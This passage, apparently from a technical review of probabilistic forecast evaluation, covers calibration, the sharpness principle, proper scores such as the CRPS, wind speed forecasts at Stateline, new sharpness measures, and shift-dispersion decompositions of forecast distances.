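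Marginal calibration alone is not enough either. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (Machete, 2011) gives an example in which outcomes are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. A forecaster divides that range into n equal parts, picks one at random each time and issues a uniform distribution over it. The average forecast matches the distribution of the outcomes, so the forecasts are marginally calibrated. With n = 10, each forecast is a tenth as wide as the ideal one, but nine outcomes in ten fall outside the range their forecast covers.

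Pal (2009), in *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration*, offered a proof that a forecaster with uniform PIT values must have an average variance at least as large as the ideal forecaster's. The counterexample above already contradicted this conclusion. The proof treats every case as equally likely whatever the PIT value, but in the counterexample about 95% of the PIT values below 0.05 or above 0.95 come from the first situation.

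Machete reports a further counterexample from Pal's 2010 correction. The forecaster issues an exponential distribution with mean 1 in the first situation and mean ½ in the second. The outcome is the larger of two draws from the forecast distribution in the first situation and the smaller of two in the second. The forecasts are therefore too low in the first and too high in the second, but the PIT values are uniform overall. The forecast variances total 1.25, compared with 1.31 for the ideal forecaster.

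### Auto-calibration and the expected score

Tsyplakov proved the principle under auto-calibration, the stricter condition that outcomes follow the distribution F whenever the forecaster issues F. Under this condition, opposite errors in different situations can cancel only if the forecaster issues the same distribution in both.

The proof uses the entropy of a distribution under a proper score S, which is the penalty that F expects for itself:

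e(F) = E S(F, Y), when Y follows F.

For an auto-calibrated forecaster, the average penalty over the cases in which it issues F is therefore e(F). Averaging over all the forecasts gives

E S(F, Y) = E e(F).

Unlike the left side, the right side can be computed from the forecasts alone, without outcomes. The expected score of an auto-calibrated forecaster therefore measures the spread of its forecasts.

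The CRPS of a forecast F is E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|. When the outcome y is another draw from F, the first term becomes E|X − X′|, so the entropy is ½E|X − X′|. For a normal F with standard deviation σ, this is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. The entropy under the logarithmic score is ½ log(2πeσ²). Both entropies increase with σ, so auto-calibrated normal forecasts with constant widths rank in the same order by width as by either score.

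The sharpness principle now follows from two properties of proper scores. Among all forecasts that use the same information, the ideal one has the lowest expected score. For auto-calibrated forecasts, the expected score equals the average entropy, so the ideal forecast also has the lowest average entropy among them and is the sharpest. The same argument applies to variance, which is the entropy when the proper score is the squared error of the forecast mean.

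This supports Mitchell and Wallis's objection as far as rankings are concerned. An auto-calibrated forecaster's average score has the same expected value as the average entropy of its forecasts, so adding the entropy doesn't improve the ranking. Ranking by interval width can even give the wrong order if the distributions have different shapes. Suppose an outcome is the sum of a coin toss, worth −1 or +1, and a normal error with standard deviation 0.85. A forecaster who knows only the error gives probability ½ to each of two values that are 2 apart. A second forecaster, who knows only the toss, issues a normal distribution. Both are auto-calibrated. The 90% interval is 2 wide for the first forecaster and 2.80 wide for the second, but the second has the better expected CRPS, 0.48 against 0.50.

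### When forecasts are not auto-calibrated

The identity is a special case of a more general result. Let G be the actual distribution of outcomes in the cases where the forecaster issues F. Then

E S(F, Y) = E e(G) + E d(F, G),

where d(F, G) is the extra expected penalty for issuing F instead of G. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved this for outcomes with finitely many possible values, and Pohle extended it to forecasts in general. The entropy in this formula belongs to G, not to F. A forecaster can reduce e(F) by issuing narrower distributions, but this does not reduce e(G) unless the forecasts also contain more information.

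Pohle argues that real forecasts are normally miscalibrated because forecasters work with noisy data, estimated parameters and imperfect models. Pohle found no sign of miscalibration in the mean forecasts of inflation and growth from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, but miscalibration in the Bank of England's quantile forecasts often increased at longer horizons.

Pohle adds a "noisily informed" forecaster to the 2007 simulation to show the effect of noise. This forecaster sees m, which is μ plus an independent normal error, but treats m as exactly μ and issues N(m, 1). A recalibrated version of this forecast corrects for the error by moving the centre towards zero and widening the distribution. The table gives expected values when the error has variance 1.

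| Forecaster | Width of 90% interval | Average entropy under the CRPS | Expected CRPS | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, N(μ, 1) | 3.29 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.42 |
| Recalibrated, N(m/2, 1.5) | 4.03 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.62 |
| Climatological, N(0, 2) | 4.65 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.77 |
| Noisily informed, N(m, 1) | 3.29 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 1.92 |

For the three auto-calibrated forecasters, the entropy equals the expected CRPS. The noisily informed forecaster is as sharp as the ideal one but has the worst score. Under the logarithmic score, it scores worse than the climatological forecaster once the variance of the error exceeds log 2, about 0.69. The sharpness principle cannot resolve this trade-off between using noisy information and using none, because it compares only auto-calibrated forecasts, whereas a proper score can compare all four forecasters.

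An evaluator can rarely confirm that a forecaster is auto-calibrated. That requires estimating the distribution of outcomes for each distribution the forecaster issues, and a forecaster who reacts to new information may never issue the same distribution twice. Pohle concludes that sharpness still has a practical role because it is much easier to measure than the information content of a full distribution.

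Sharpness is also useful for diagnosis, which the objection does not address. The climatological and noisily informed forecasters have almost the same CRPS, 0.80 and 0.82. The climatological forecaster's entropy equals its score, so it can improve only by obtaining new information. The noisily informed forecaster's entropy is 0.26 below its score, which shows that it is miscalibrated. Recalibrating it would lower its CRPS to 0.69 without new data. A coverage check would also detect the fault, since the forecaster's 90% intervals cover only 76% of outcomes, but the gap between score and entropy measures the fault in CRPS units.

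A forecaster can lack such a gap without being auto-calibrated. For the unfocused forecaster in the 2007 simulation, average entropy and expected CRPS are both 0.63, but sorting its forecasts exposes clear biases.

Width also has less sampling error than a score. Over 100 rounds, the ideal forecaster's average CRPS has a standard error of 0.04, while the width of its forecasts is the same in every round. If two forecasters are known to be auto-calibrated, comparing their average entropies can therefore detect a small difference in expected score in far fewer rounds than comparing their scores. Without that knowledge, the same comparison would rate the noisily informed forecaster equal to the ideal one.

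## Wind speed forecasts at Stateline

The simulations used forecasters whose faults were known in advance, but Gneiting and colleagues also applied their approach to real forecasts of wind speed at the Stateline wind energy centre, on the Vansycle ridge at the border between Oregon and Washington. Each forecast is a probability distribution for the hourly average wind speed two hours ahead. Grid operators use forecasts at this range to schedule other sources of electricity. In the test period, from May to November 2003, each method produced 5,136 hourly forecasts.

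### Three forecasting methods

The persistence method centres its forecast on the latest hourly wind speed. To turn this point forecast into a distribution, it adds each of the point forecast's last 19 errors to the latest speed and raises any negative results to zero. This gives 19 equally likely values, and the 90% interval runs from the lowest to the highest. If the errors are symmetric about zero and come in no particular order, the next outcome has an 18 in 20 chance of falling inside the interval. The method should therefore have nearly correct coverage without modelling the wind.

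The autoregressive method predicts the wind speed at Vansycle from recent speeds there, after removing the average daily cycle. It estimates its coefficients from the previous 40 days and issues a normal distribution, reassigning any probability of negative speeds to a speed of zero. The distribution's width changes only slowly, as the 40-day window moves forward.

*Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting at the Stateline Wind Energy Center* (Gneiting, Larson and colleagues, 2004) describes the regime-switching space–time method, or RST, which adds measurements from two other towers. The Columbia River Gorge channels the region's winds east or west. When the wind is westerly at Goodnoe Hills, 146 km west of Vansycle, the wind speed there has a correlation of 0.61 with that at Vansycle two hours later. In easterly winds, Goodnoe Hills is downwind and the correlation is only 0.30. RST therefore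 uses a separate equation for each regime and leaves Goodnoe Hills out of the easterly one when predicting the centre of the forecast distribution. Both equations include the second tower, Kennewick, which is 39 km northwest of Vansycle.

RST also issues a normal distribution with the negative part moved to zero, but its standard deviation varies from hour to hour:

σ = b₀ + b₁v,

where v is the root mean square of the last two hourly changes in wind speed at the three towers. The forecast widens after the wind has been changeable. The coefficients are those that minimise the average CRPS over the previous 45 days.

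### Widths beside coverage

The table gives widths, CRPS and mean absolute error in metres per second (m/s).

| Method | Average width of 50% interval | Coverage of 50% interval | Average width of 90% interval | Coverage of 90% interval | CRPS | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 2.63 | 50.9% | 7.51 | 89.2% | 1.20 | 1.61 |
| Autoregressive | 2.74 | 55.6% | 6.55 | 90.4% | 1.12 | 1.53 |
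| RST | 2.20 | 51.2% | 5.31 | 88.4% | 0.97 | 1.34 |

RST has the narrowest intervals at both levels, and its 90% intervals are 19% shorter than the autoregressive ones. However, the coverage of RST's 90% intervals is 1.6 percentage points too low. If the 5,136 cases were independent, the standard error of the coverage would be 0.4 points, so the shortfall is probably more than chance, although dependence between neighbouring hours makes this less certain.

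Assuming normal errors, a rough correction to 90% coverage would widen RST's intervals by about 5%, to an average of 5.56 m/s, and narrow the autoregressive intervals to 6.47 m/s. RST's intervals would then be 14% narrower than the autoregressive ones, so differences in coverage account for about a quarter of the original gap in width.

An interval score penalizes both wide intervals and misses. In a 2004 presentation of the same forecasts, Gneiting used a proper score equal to 0.2 times the width of the 90% interval plus 4 times the distance by which an outcome falls outside it. RST had the lower, and therefore better, score in every month, with an average of 1.53 against 1.79 for the autoregressive method. RST missed more often, but the published figures imply that its misses were smaller, at about 1.0 m/s on average against 1.3 m/s for the autoregressive method.

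### Rankings that depend on the interval level

Persistence is sharper than the autoregressive method at the 50% level and more diffuse at the 90% level because their forecast distributions have different shapes. A normal distribution's 90% interval is 2.44 times as long as its 50% interval, and the autoregressive method's average intervals have nearly the same ratio, 2.39. For persistence, the ratio is 2.86. Using only 19 values would raise the ratio to about 2.6 even if the errors were normal. The remaining excess suggests that most two-hour changes in wind speed were small and a few were large, which gives the distribution a narrow center and long tails.

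Which of the two methods is sharper therefore depends on the interval level. However, the autoregressive 50% intervals contain 55.6% of the outcomes, so they are longer than they need to be. With the same normal correction as before, the 50% intervals would average 2.41 m/s for the autoregressive method and 2.58 m/s for persistence, and the autoregressive method would be sharper at both levels.

The PIT histogram of the autoregressive forecasts has a hump, whereas those of persistence and RST look flat. A forecast that ignores changes in predictability can be too wide in the middle and about right at the 90% level. Suppose that calm and gusty hours are equally common, and that forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1 in calm hours and 3 in gusty hours. If the forecast is always a normal distribution with the correct overall variance, 5, its 50% interval covers 63% of outcomes and its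 90% interval covers 89%. This can be only part of the explanation at Stateline, because the hump became only slightly less pronounced when Gneiting, Larson and colleagues let the variance of the autoregressive forecasts change from hour to hour. They suspect that the way they estimated the model's parameters also made the distributions too wide.

The size of RST's advantage also depends on the type of interval. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) compares the 90% points of the RST forecasts with those of an autoregressive method whose variance changes, over the same test period. About 89.7% of outcomes fall below the RST values and 90.9% below the autoregressive ones. Wind speed cannot be negative, so each value is also the length of a one-sided interval that starts at zero. The average lengths are 9.2 and 9.7 m/s. They differ by only 5% because most of each length is the wind speed itself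 rather than uncertainty about it. A one-sided interval also becomes shorter if the whole forecast is biased downward, so its length is a less reliable measure of sharpness than the length of a central interval.

### The sharpness diagram

In the 2007 simulation, most forecasters' intervals had the same width in every round, so the average width described them fully. In real forecasts, widths vary with conditions. RST's intervals at Stateline, for example, were considerably shorter in easterly winds than in westerly ones. Gneiting and colleagues therefore proposed a sharpness diagram, which shows the distribution of widths as box plots, an idea they took from a 2004 paper by Bremnes on rainfall forecasts. Each method has one box plot for its 50% intervals and another for its 90% intervals, and each plot marks the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of 5,136 interval widths.

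Forecasters with the same average interval width can differ in coverage and CRPS, as the example of calm and gusty hours shows. A forecaster who always issues a standard deviation of 2 has an average 90% interval width of 6.58, and so does one who correctly issues 1 in calm hours and 3 in gusty hours. The first forecaster's intervals cover 99.9% of outcomes in calm hours but only 73% in gusty hours, and the expected CRPS is 1.20, compared with 1.13 for the second forecaster. In a sharpness diagram, the first forecaster's box plot would collapse to a line at 6.58, while the second's would stretch from 3.29 to 9.87.

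More variable interval widths do not necessarily make a forecast better. Persistence had the most variable widths at Stateline, followed by RST and then the autoregressive method, yet persistence had the worst CRPS. Nineteen errors are a small sample, so their extremes can vary considerably even when the weather remains equally predictable. A sharpness diagram contains no outcomes, so it cannot show whether the wide intervals fall in the hours when wind speed is harder to predict. An evaluator could check this by computing coverage separately for the narrow and wide intervals.

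Gneiting and colleagues looked for the same problem in the order of the PIT values. If two-hour-ahead forecasts are ideal, their PIT values can be dependent only between neighbouring hours. The PIT values for the RST method were consistent with this. Those for the autoregressive method were correlated at lags of up to five hours, and Gneiting and colleagues took this as a sign that predictability was changing faster than the widths of the method's forecasts.

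Letting the width vary produced only a small gain, however. Gneiting, Larson and colleagues tested RST with and without the volatility term. Averaged over the seven months, the version with the term had slightly longer 90% intervals, 5.31 m/s against 5.25, but its CRPS was about 0.01 m/s better. In October, the term lengthened the average interval from 5.15 to 5.45 m/s and improved the CRPS from 1.10 to 1.08, so choosing the version with the shorter intervals would again have meant choosing the one with the worse CRPS.

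### What drove the difference in scores

RST had the best CRPS, followed by the autoregressive method and then persistence. RST beat the autoregressive method in each of the seven months. If the two methods were equally good and the months independent, the chance of RST winning all seven would be 1 in 128.

Mean absolute error, which uses only the point forecasts, ranks the methods in the same order as CRPS and explains most of the differences in CRPS. RST's mean absolute error is 12% lower than the autoregressive method's, and its CRPS is 13% lower. For a correct normal forecast of constant width, the expected CRPS is 0.71 times the mean absolute error. The ratios at Stateline are 0.72 for RST, 0.73 for the autoregressive method and 0.75 for persistence, so each method's forecast widths suited its errors fairly well. RST was better mainly because its centres were closer to the outcomes,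 which justified narrower intervals. Its advantage came chiefly from the additional towers and the separate regimes, which together lowered the CRPS by about 0.14 m/s, far more than the volatility term did.

November is an exception to the agreement between mean absolute error and CRPS. The autoregressive method had a slightly higher mean absolute error than persistence, 1.54 against 1.51 m/s, but a lower CRPS, 1.13 against 1.16, because the spread and shape of its distributions compensated for their less accurate centres.

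### A fault at low wind speeds

Marginal calibration plots, which show the difference between the average forecast and the outcomes, departed from zero for all three methods, especially at low wind speeds and for the autoregressive method. This fault was not visible in the widths. Hourly averages below 1 m/s almost never occurred at Vansycle, yet the forecasts gave some probability to a speed of exactly zero. Gneiting also drew one random value from each forecast. The 5th percentile was 1.56 m/s for the observations, 1.30 for the RST draws and 0.92 for the autoregressive draws.

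For RST, the cause was how it treated negative speeds. For example, a normal distribution with mean 2 m/s and standard deviation 1.7 m/s has about 12% of its probability below zero, and RST moved all of that to exactly zero. Gneiting and colleagues suggested a truncated normal distribution instead, which discards the negative part and scales up the rest. In this example, the change lowers the probability of a speed below 1 m/s from 28% to 18%.

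Hering and Genton (2010), in *Powering Up With Space-Time Wind Forecasting*, give results for a truncated version of the original model on the same 5,136 hours, with one predictor fewer in the easterly equation. They report that the change brought small but consistent improvements. The CRPS fell from 0.97 m/s for the original to 0.96 m/s, and coverage of the 90% intervals rose from 88.4% to 89.4%. The truncated version was slightly less sharp, as the average width of these intervals grew from 5.31 to 5.44 m/s. It had little bias, with an average centre of 7.02 m/s compared with an average observed wind speed of 7.13 m/s.

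Hering and Genton compared this version with their own model, which replaces the two regimes with the sine and cosine of the wind direction. Their model's 90% intervals were wider, at 5.52 m/s, but covered 90.0% of the outcomes. Under the normal approximation, widening the RST intervals to 90% coverage would make them 5.53 m/s long, which removes the apparent difference in sharpness. The two models also had the same CRPS and the same mean absolute error.

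The width of a forecast interval in metres per second does not translate directly into uncertainty about electricity output. The turbine that Hering and Genton used as a reference starts at 3.5 m/s, reaches full power at 13.5 m/s and shuts down at 25 m/s. Between 3.5 and 13.5 m/s, output rises roughly with the cube of the wind speed. The turbine therefore runs at full power throughout an interval from 15 to 20 m/s, while its output varies about sixfold across an interval from 6 to 11 m/s. When Hering and Genton scored point forecasts by their errors in power, with a heavier penalty for underestimates, the truncated RST model reduced the average penalty by 29% compared with persistence. Its average penalty did not differ significantly from that of their own model.

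## Two recent proposals for measuring spread

At Stateline, persistence was sharper than the autoregressive method at the 50% level and more diffuse at the 90% level. Other measures of width can give even more conflicting results, because each reduces a whole distribution to one number differently. A 2025 proposal scores how concentrated a forecast is, regardless of where its probability lies. Another, from 2024, compares two distributions and separates differences in location from differences in spread.

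### What the usual measures respond to

Three artificial forecasts show how the usual measures differ. The first is N(0, 1). The second is a two-peaked, equal mixture of N(−3, 0.5²) and N(3, 0.5²). The third gives 98% of its probability to N(0, 1) and 2% to N(20, 1). Entropy is again the expected logarithmic score of a forecast when the outcome is drawn from that forecast.

| Forecast | Width of 90% interval | Standard deviation | Entropy |
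|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | 3.29 | 1.00 | 1.42 |
| Two peaks | 7.28 | 3.04 | 1.42 |
| Outlier | 3.51 | 2.97 | 1.52 |

The last two forecasts have about the same standard deviation, because squaring the distance from the mean gives a remote 2% of the probability a large influence. Moving the outlying peak from 20 to 40 would raise the standard deviation to 5.69 without changing the other two measures. The outlier barely affects the 90% interval, because its 2% lies within the top 5% that the interval excludes. But the interval's width can change abruptly, and would be 20.6 if the outlying peak held 6% of the probability instead of 2%.

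The two-peaked forecast has the same entropy as N(0, 1). Each peak is half as wide, which lowers the entropy by log 2, but there are two of them, which raises it by log 2. The distance between the peaks does not affect the entropy as long as they do not overlap. Central intervals, however, include the gap, so the 50% interval runs from −3 to 3 although the forecast gives almost no probability to values near the middle.

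Interval width and standard deviation have the units of the outcome. Changing from metres per second to kilometres per hour multiplies both by 3.6 but adds log 3.6, or 1.28, to the entropy. Entropy can also be negative; for N(0, 0.1²) it is −0.88. A single entropy value is therefore hard to interpret, though the difference between two entropies does not depend on the units.

For forecasts of several variables at once, meteorologists sometimes use determinant sharpness, (det Σ)^(1/(2d)), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the forecast and d is the number of variables. With two uncorrelated variables, this is the square root of the product of their standard deviations, so standard deviations of 10 and 0.1 give the same value as two standard deviations of 1. Correlation lowers the value. If both standard deviations are 1 and the correlation is 0.9, determinant sharpness is 0.66, and with perfect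 correlation it is 0, no matter how uncertain each variable is.

None of these measures shows on which side of the centre the uncertainty lies. *An Interval-Score ROC Curve for Assessment, Calibration and Ensembling of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2026) shows that two different forecasts with the same median can have equally wide central intervals at every level. For example, one forecast might spread half its probability evenly from 0 to 4 and half evenly from 4 to 6, while another spreads half evenly from 2 to 4 and half evenly from 4 to 8. These forecasts are mirror images, so their standard deviations and entropies are also equal. A user worried only about high values would still want to tell them apart.

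Interval width has a further weakness: it can increase on average when auto-calibrated forecasters have more information, although additional information should not make their forecasts less sharp on average. Jordan identified this weakness in 2026, and Syrjänen (2025), in *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models*, uses it as a test for sharpness measures. Suppose that an outcome is 1 on 4% of days and 0 on the others. A forecaster who knows only this has a 90% interval that contains only 0, so its width is 0. A better-informed forecaster knows that the probability of a 1 is 8% on half of the days and zero on the rest. The 90% interval then runs from 0 to 1 on half of the days, so the average width rises to 0.5, although the average standard deviation falls from 0.20 to 0.14.

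### Yes/no events

A forecast for a yes/no event is a single probability, so evaluators usually measure sharpness as the standard deviation of the probabilities issued over a series of forecasts. Here a larger spread means a sharper forecaster, because the probabilities are closer to 0 and 1. If an event occurs on 10% of days, a forecaster who always says 10% has a spread of 0. One who says 50% on a fifth of the days and 0% on the rest has a spread of 0.2. A perfect forecaster would say only 0% or 100% and have a spread of √(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.3.

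Hess (2025), in *Radar Maxima*, divides the forecaster's spread by this perfect spread to get a normalised sharpness. The German weather service's Radar Maxima product corrects ensemble forecasts of heavy rain using past radar measurements. It gives the probability that rainfall, taken as a high percentile of the radar values within 40 km of a station, exceeds 5 mm in an hour. In forecasts for 399 stations in 2024, its normalised sharpness fell from 80% to 60% as the lead time increased. For the raw ensemble's forecasts at single points, it fell from just below 60% to between 30% and 40%. Calibration alone does not account for the gap, because the two sets of forecasts concern different events and rain over an area is easier to predict than rain at a point.

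The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0). If the probabilities are calibrated, the square of normalised sharpness equals the proportional improvement in the Brier score over always forecasting the base rate. Normalised sharpness of 80% would then correspond to a 64% improvement, and 60% to a 36% improvement. However, probabilities above about 5% were too high in both the raw point forecasts and Radar Maxima, so part of their spread was error.

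### A Gini coefficient for probabilities

Syrjänen proposes four axioms for a sharpness measure S on a finite set of outcomes:

- Normalisation: S is 0 only for the uniform distribution and 1 only when a single outcome has all the probability.
- Symmetry: S depends on the probabilities but not on which outcomes have them.
- Continuity: small changes in the probabilities do not make S jump.
- Monotonicity: S rises when probability moves from a less likely outcome to a more likely one without changing their order.

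The measure sorts the n probabilities from smallest to largest, p₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ p₍ₙ₎, and takes a weighted sum:

S = Σ p₍ⱼ₎ (2j − n − 1)/(n − 1).

This is a rescaled version of the Gini coefficient, the standard measure of income inequality, with probabilities in place of incomes. With four outcomes, the weights are −1, −⅓, ⅓ and 1. The forecast {0, 0, ½, ½} scores ½ × ⅓ + ½ × 1 = 2/3, and {0, 0, ¼, ¾} scores 5/6.

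Syrjänen derives the formula by starting at the least likely outcome and comparing each probability with an equal share of the remaining probability. In {0, 0, ¼, ¾}, the first two outcomes have zero probability, so each has a relative shortfall of 1. The third has ¼ where an equal share would be ½, so its shortfall is ½. The average of the three shortfalls is 5/6. A simpler measure, the total variation distance from the uniform distribution, would give both forecasts 2/3 after rescaling, because it does not respond to how probability is divided between the two likely outcomes.

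The next table adds variances, with the outcomes numbered 1 to 4 in order.

| Forecast | Syrjänen's measure | Entropy | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 0, ½, ½} | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| {0, 0, ¼, ¾} | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| {½, 0, 0, ½} | 0.67 | 0.69 | 2.25 |
| {0, ½, ½, 0} | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| {0.03, 0.07, 0.23, 0.67} | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| {0.19, 0.32, 0.30, 0.19} | 0.17 | 1.36 | 1.01 |
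| {0.86, 0, 0.02, 0.12} | 0.89 | 0.46 | 1.00 |

Entropy, reversed and rescaled to run from 0 to 1, also satisfies the four axioms, so they do not single out this formula. Syrjänen's choice also rests on a linear principle, by which spreading the probability evenly over k of the n outcomes scores (n − k)/(n − 1). The two measures can therefore disagree. By entropy, {0, 0, ½, ½} is more concentrated than {0.03, 0.07, 0.23, 0.67}, but by Syrjänen's measure it is slightly less concentrated. The axioms do not determine whether a forecast that rules out two outcomes is sharper than one with a clear favourite.

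### Whether distance should count

Symmetry is the most debatable axiom. It suits outcomes with no natural order, such as which of four species an animal is. It also suits a user who must prepare separately for every likely outcome, since the forecasts {½, 0, 0, ½} and {0, ½, ½, 0} each require two preparations.

For wind speed or temperature, the distance between outcomes usually matters. A user who has to choose one value to minimize the expected squared error would choose 2.5 under either forecast, but the expected squared error would be 2.25 under the first and 0.25 under the second. The entropy associated with the CRPS is 0.75 for the first and 0.25 for the second. If both forecasts were auto-calibrated, the first would therefore have three times the expected CRPS of the second, and Syrjänen's measure would not show this difference.

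Syrjänen presents the measure as a complement to variance. The last two forecasts in the table have almost the same variance but score 0.17 and 0.89, because one is spread across all four outcomes and the other favours one end while keeping some probability at the opposite end. A moderate score with a high variance suggests peaks that are far apart.

### Continuous outcomes and the bounded range

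For a continuous outcome, Syrjänen sorts the values of the density instead of the probabilities. If the possible range has length L and f↑(t) is the density rearranged in increasing order, then

S = (2/L) ∫₀ᴸ t f↑(t) dt − 1.

A forecast spread evenly over a quarter of the range scores ¾, even if that quarter is in separate pieces. With several variables, L is the area or volume of the range. Unlike interval width, the measure passes Jordan's test, so extra information cannot make auto-calibrated forecasts less sharp on average.

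For a normal forecast well inside the range, S is about 1 − 3.19σ/L. It therefore ranks these forecasts by standard deviation, and it adds information only when forecasts differ in shape. On a range from −10 to 10, both N(0, 1) and the earlier two-peaked forecast score 0.84.

The measure requires a bounded range because no uniform distribution exists on an infinite one. Syrjänen suggests using the same range for all forecasts, wide enough to hold at least 99% of the probability of each, and cutting off the rest. The choice of range can change the scores considerably. Suppose a forecaster narrows the likely wind vector from a square of 4 m/s per side to one of 2 m/s. On a range of 10 × 10 m/s the score rises from 0.84 to 0.96, but on a range of 50 × 50 m/s it rises only from 0.9936 to 0.9984. Multiplying 1 − S by the area of the range gives 16 and then 4 (m/s)² in both cases. This product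 is easier to compare between studies than the score, and for a normal forecast of one variable it is 3.19σ.

The revised version of Syrjänen's paper applies the measure to ensemble forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For global rainfall three days ahead in January 2021, maps of the score closely matched maps of 90% interval width and standard deviation. For wind at four locations, the score also agreed closely with entropy and determinant sharpness one day ahead. Five days ahead, the measures sometimes disagreed. For example, two forecasts with about the same determinant sharpness scored 0.81 and 0.94. An area of 10 × 10 m/s was about 3.7% of the range, so these scores correspond to forecasts spread evenly over squares with sides of about 23 and 13 m/s.

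Syrjänen also simulated four forecasters who predicted economic growth, inflation and the change in unemployment each month for a year, with each variable limited to between −3 and 3 percentage points. By the end, their energy scores (a version of the CRPS for several variables) were similar, but their distributions had different shapes. One forecaster gradually shifted probability toward both a central scenario and extreme outcomes, which made entropy and Syrjänen's measure diverge. Another initially divided the probability between two economic regimes. The energy score reflected the distance between these regimes, but entropy and Syrjänen's measure did not. In the real-data examples, Syrjänen's measure mostly agreed with existing measures, and it added the clearest information when forecasts were built to have unusual shapes.

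### Separating a shift from a difference in spread

Resin, Wolffram and colleagues (2024), in *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances*, compare two whole distributions, F and G. One measure of their difference is the area validation metric, ∫|F(x) − G(x)| dx, which is the area between their cumulative curves. Another is the Cramér distance, ∫(F(x) − G(x))² dx. Both are zero only when F and G are identical, but neither shows whether the distributions differ in location or in spread.

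For the area, the method compares the central intervals of F and G at every level. The difference in their lengths counts as dispersion, and the shift is twice the shortest distance one interval would have to move to lie inside the other. For example, if F = N(1, 2²) and G = N(0, 1), their 50% intervals run from −0.35 to 2.35 and from −0.67 to 0.67. The lengths differ by 1.35, and G's interval would have to move about 0.33 to lie inside F's, so the shift is 0.65. These add up to 2.00, the total distance between corresponding endpoints. At the 90% level, G's interval already lies inside F's, so the whole difference counts as dispersion. Averaging each quantity over all levels and halving it gives the two components of the area. The Cramér distance requires comparisons between intervals at different levels, but the principle is similar.

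Each normal distribution in the table is compared with N(0, 1), using closed formulas from Resin and colleagues.

| Distribution | Area: shift | Area: dispersion | Cramér: shift | Cramér: dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(1, 1) | 1.00 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 |
| N(0, 2²) | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.09 |
| N(1, 2²) | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Moving the mean by 1 has about the same effect on the area as doubling the standard deviation, but three times the effect on the Cramér distance. In the last row, dispersion makes up 68% of the area and 34% of the Cramér distance. Resin and colleagues proved that, for normal distributions, dispersion's share is never larger under the Cramér distance than under the area.

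Forecasts with the same bias can have different shift components. The mean is 1 too high in both the first and last rows, but the shift is smaller in the last because the wider intervals often contain the narrower ones. Replacing G with a single outcome turns the Cramér distance into the CRPS, and the dispersion component is then the score the forecast would receive if the outcome fell on its median. For an ideal N(0, 1) forecast, dispersion accounts for 0.23 of the expected CRPS of 0.56. The remaining 0.33 counts as shift, although the forecast has no bias, because outcomes fall above and below the median.

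The method also has no component for shape. When Resin and colleagues compared a uniform distribution from −1.6 to 1.6 with N(0, 1), they found nearly equal amounts of extra and reduced dispersion, because the uniform distribution has longer intervals than the normal at some levels and shorter ones at others.

### Climate models and an inflation survey

The first case study concerns 29 climate models and the highest temperature of each summer month in Europe from 1979 to 2005. An earlier evaluation had ranked the models by the Cramér distance between simulated and observed distributions, averaged over 136 grid cells. Resin and colleagues found that, for most models, shifts in one direction dominated, so these models were systematically too warm or too cold. HadGEM2-ES was an exception. It overpredicted in some cells and underpredicted in others, so it had shifts of similar size in both directions.

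The simulated distributions were also consistently too wide. This excess width made up a substantial part of the area for some models but was largely negligible in the Cramér distance. HadCM3, whose distributions were much too wide, therefore ranked considerably worse by area than by Cramér distance.

The second case study uses an experiment by Becker and colleagues from December 2021, in which people assigned probabilities to ranges, or bins, of future inflation. The experimenters moved the bins for some respondents and changed the bin widths for others. Resin and colleagues compared the average response in each group with the average response to the standard bins. The distances below are in percentage points.

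| Change to the bins | Area | Share from dispersion | Cramér distance | Share from dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved down by 12 points | 4.56 | 60% | 0.82 | 35% |
| Moved up by 12 points | 2.03 | 20% | 0.21 | 4% |
| A quarter as wide | 1.34 | 37% | 0.12 | 13% |
| Half as wide | 0.86 | 91% | 0.05 | 66% |
| Four times as wide | 5.06 | 93% | 0.49 | 75% |

The responses moved in the same direction as the bins, and wider bins produced more diffuse forecasts. The width of a survey forecast therefore depends partly on the questionnaire, not only on the respondents' uncertainty. Inflation was high at the time, so when the bins were narrow or had been moved down, many respondents expected values that only the open-ended top bin covered. This helps to explain why bins a quarter as wide mainly shifted the responses downward. The figures are approximate because Resin and colleagues had to assume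 how the probability was distributed within the bins.

### Why the CRPS responds weakly to width

Under the CRPS, the Cramér distance d(F, G) is the extra expected penalty for issuing F when outcomes follow G. For each x, the expected squared gap between F(x) and the outcome's step function is G(x)(1 − G(x)) + (F(x) − G(x))². Only the second term depends on F, and its integral over x is the Cramér distance. The CRPS therefore shares the Cramér distance's weak response to spread. In the first example, the wide and shifted forecasts nearly tied under the CRPS, but their area distances from the ideal forecast are 0.80 and 0.57.

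For small errors around an ideal N(0, 1) forecast, a centre that is wrong by δ adds about 0.28δ² to the expected CRPS, and a standard deviation that is wrong by a fraction ε adds about 0.14ε². A width error therefore adds half as much as a shift of the same size. Under the logarithmic score, the additions are 0.5δ² and ε², so the width error adds twice as much as the shift. A standard deviation that is 10% too large raises the expected CRPS by only 0.24%, although the 90% intervals then cover 93% of outcomes. Coverage or a PIT histogram shows such a fault better than a small difference in average CRPS does.

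Replacing the Cramér distance with the area would give more weight to spread, but Resin and colleagues note that the area is not a proper measure, unlike the Cramér distance, so it may not reward truthful forecasts. The weak response to spread is not a defect for a user whose losses resemble the CRPS, but it matters more to someone who depends on the probabilities of extremes. If the true distribution is N(0, 1), a forecast of N(0, 0.5²) has an expected CRPS only 8% worse than the ideal forecast, but it puts the probability of an outcome above 2 at about 1 in 30,000, when the true probability is 1 in 44.

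## Ebola forecasts in Sierra Leone

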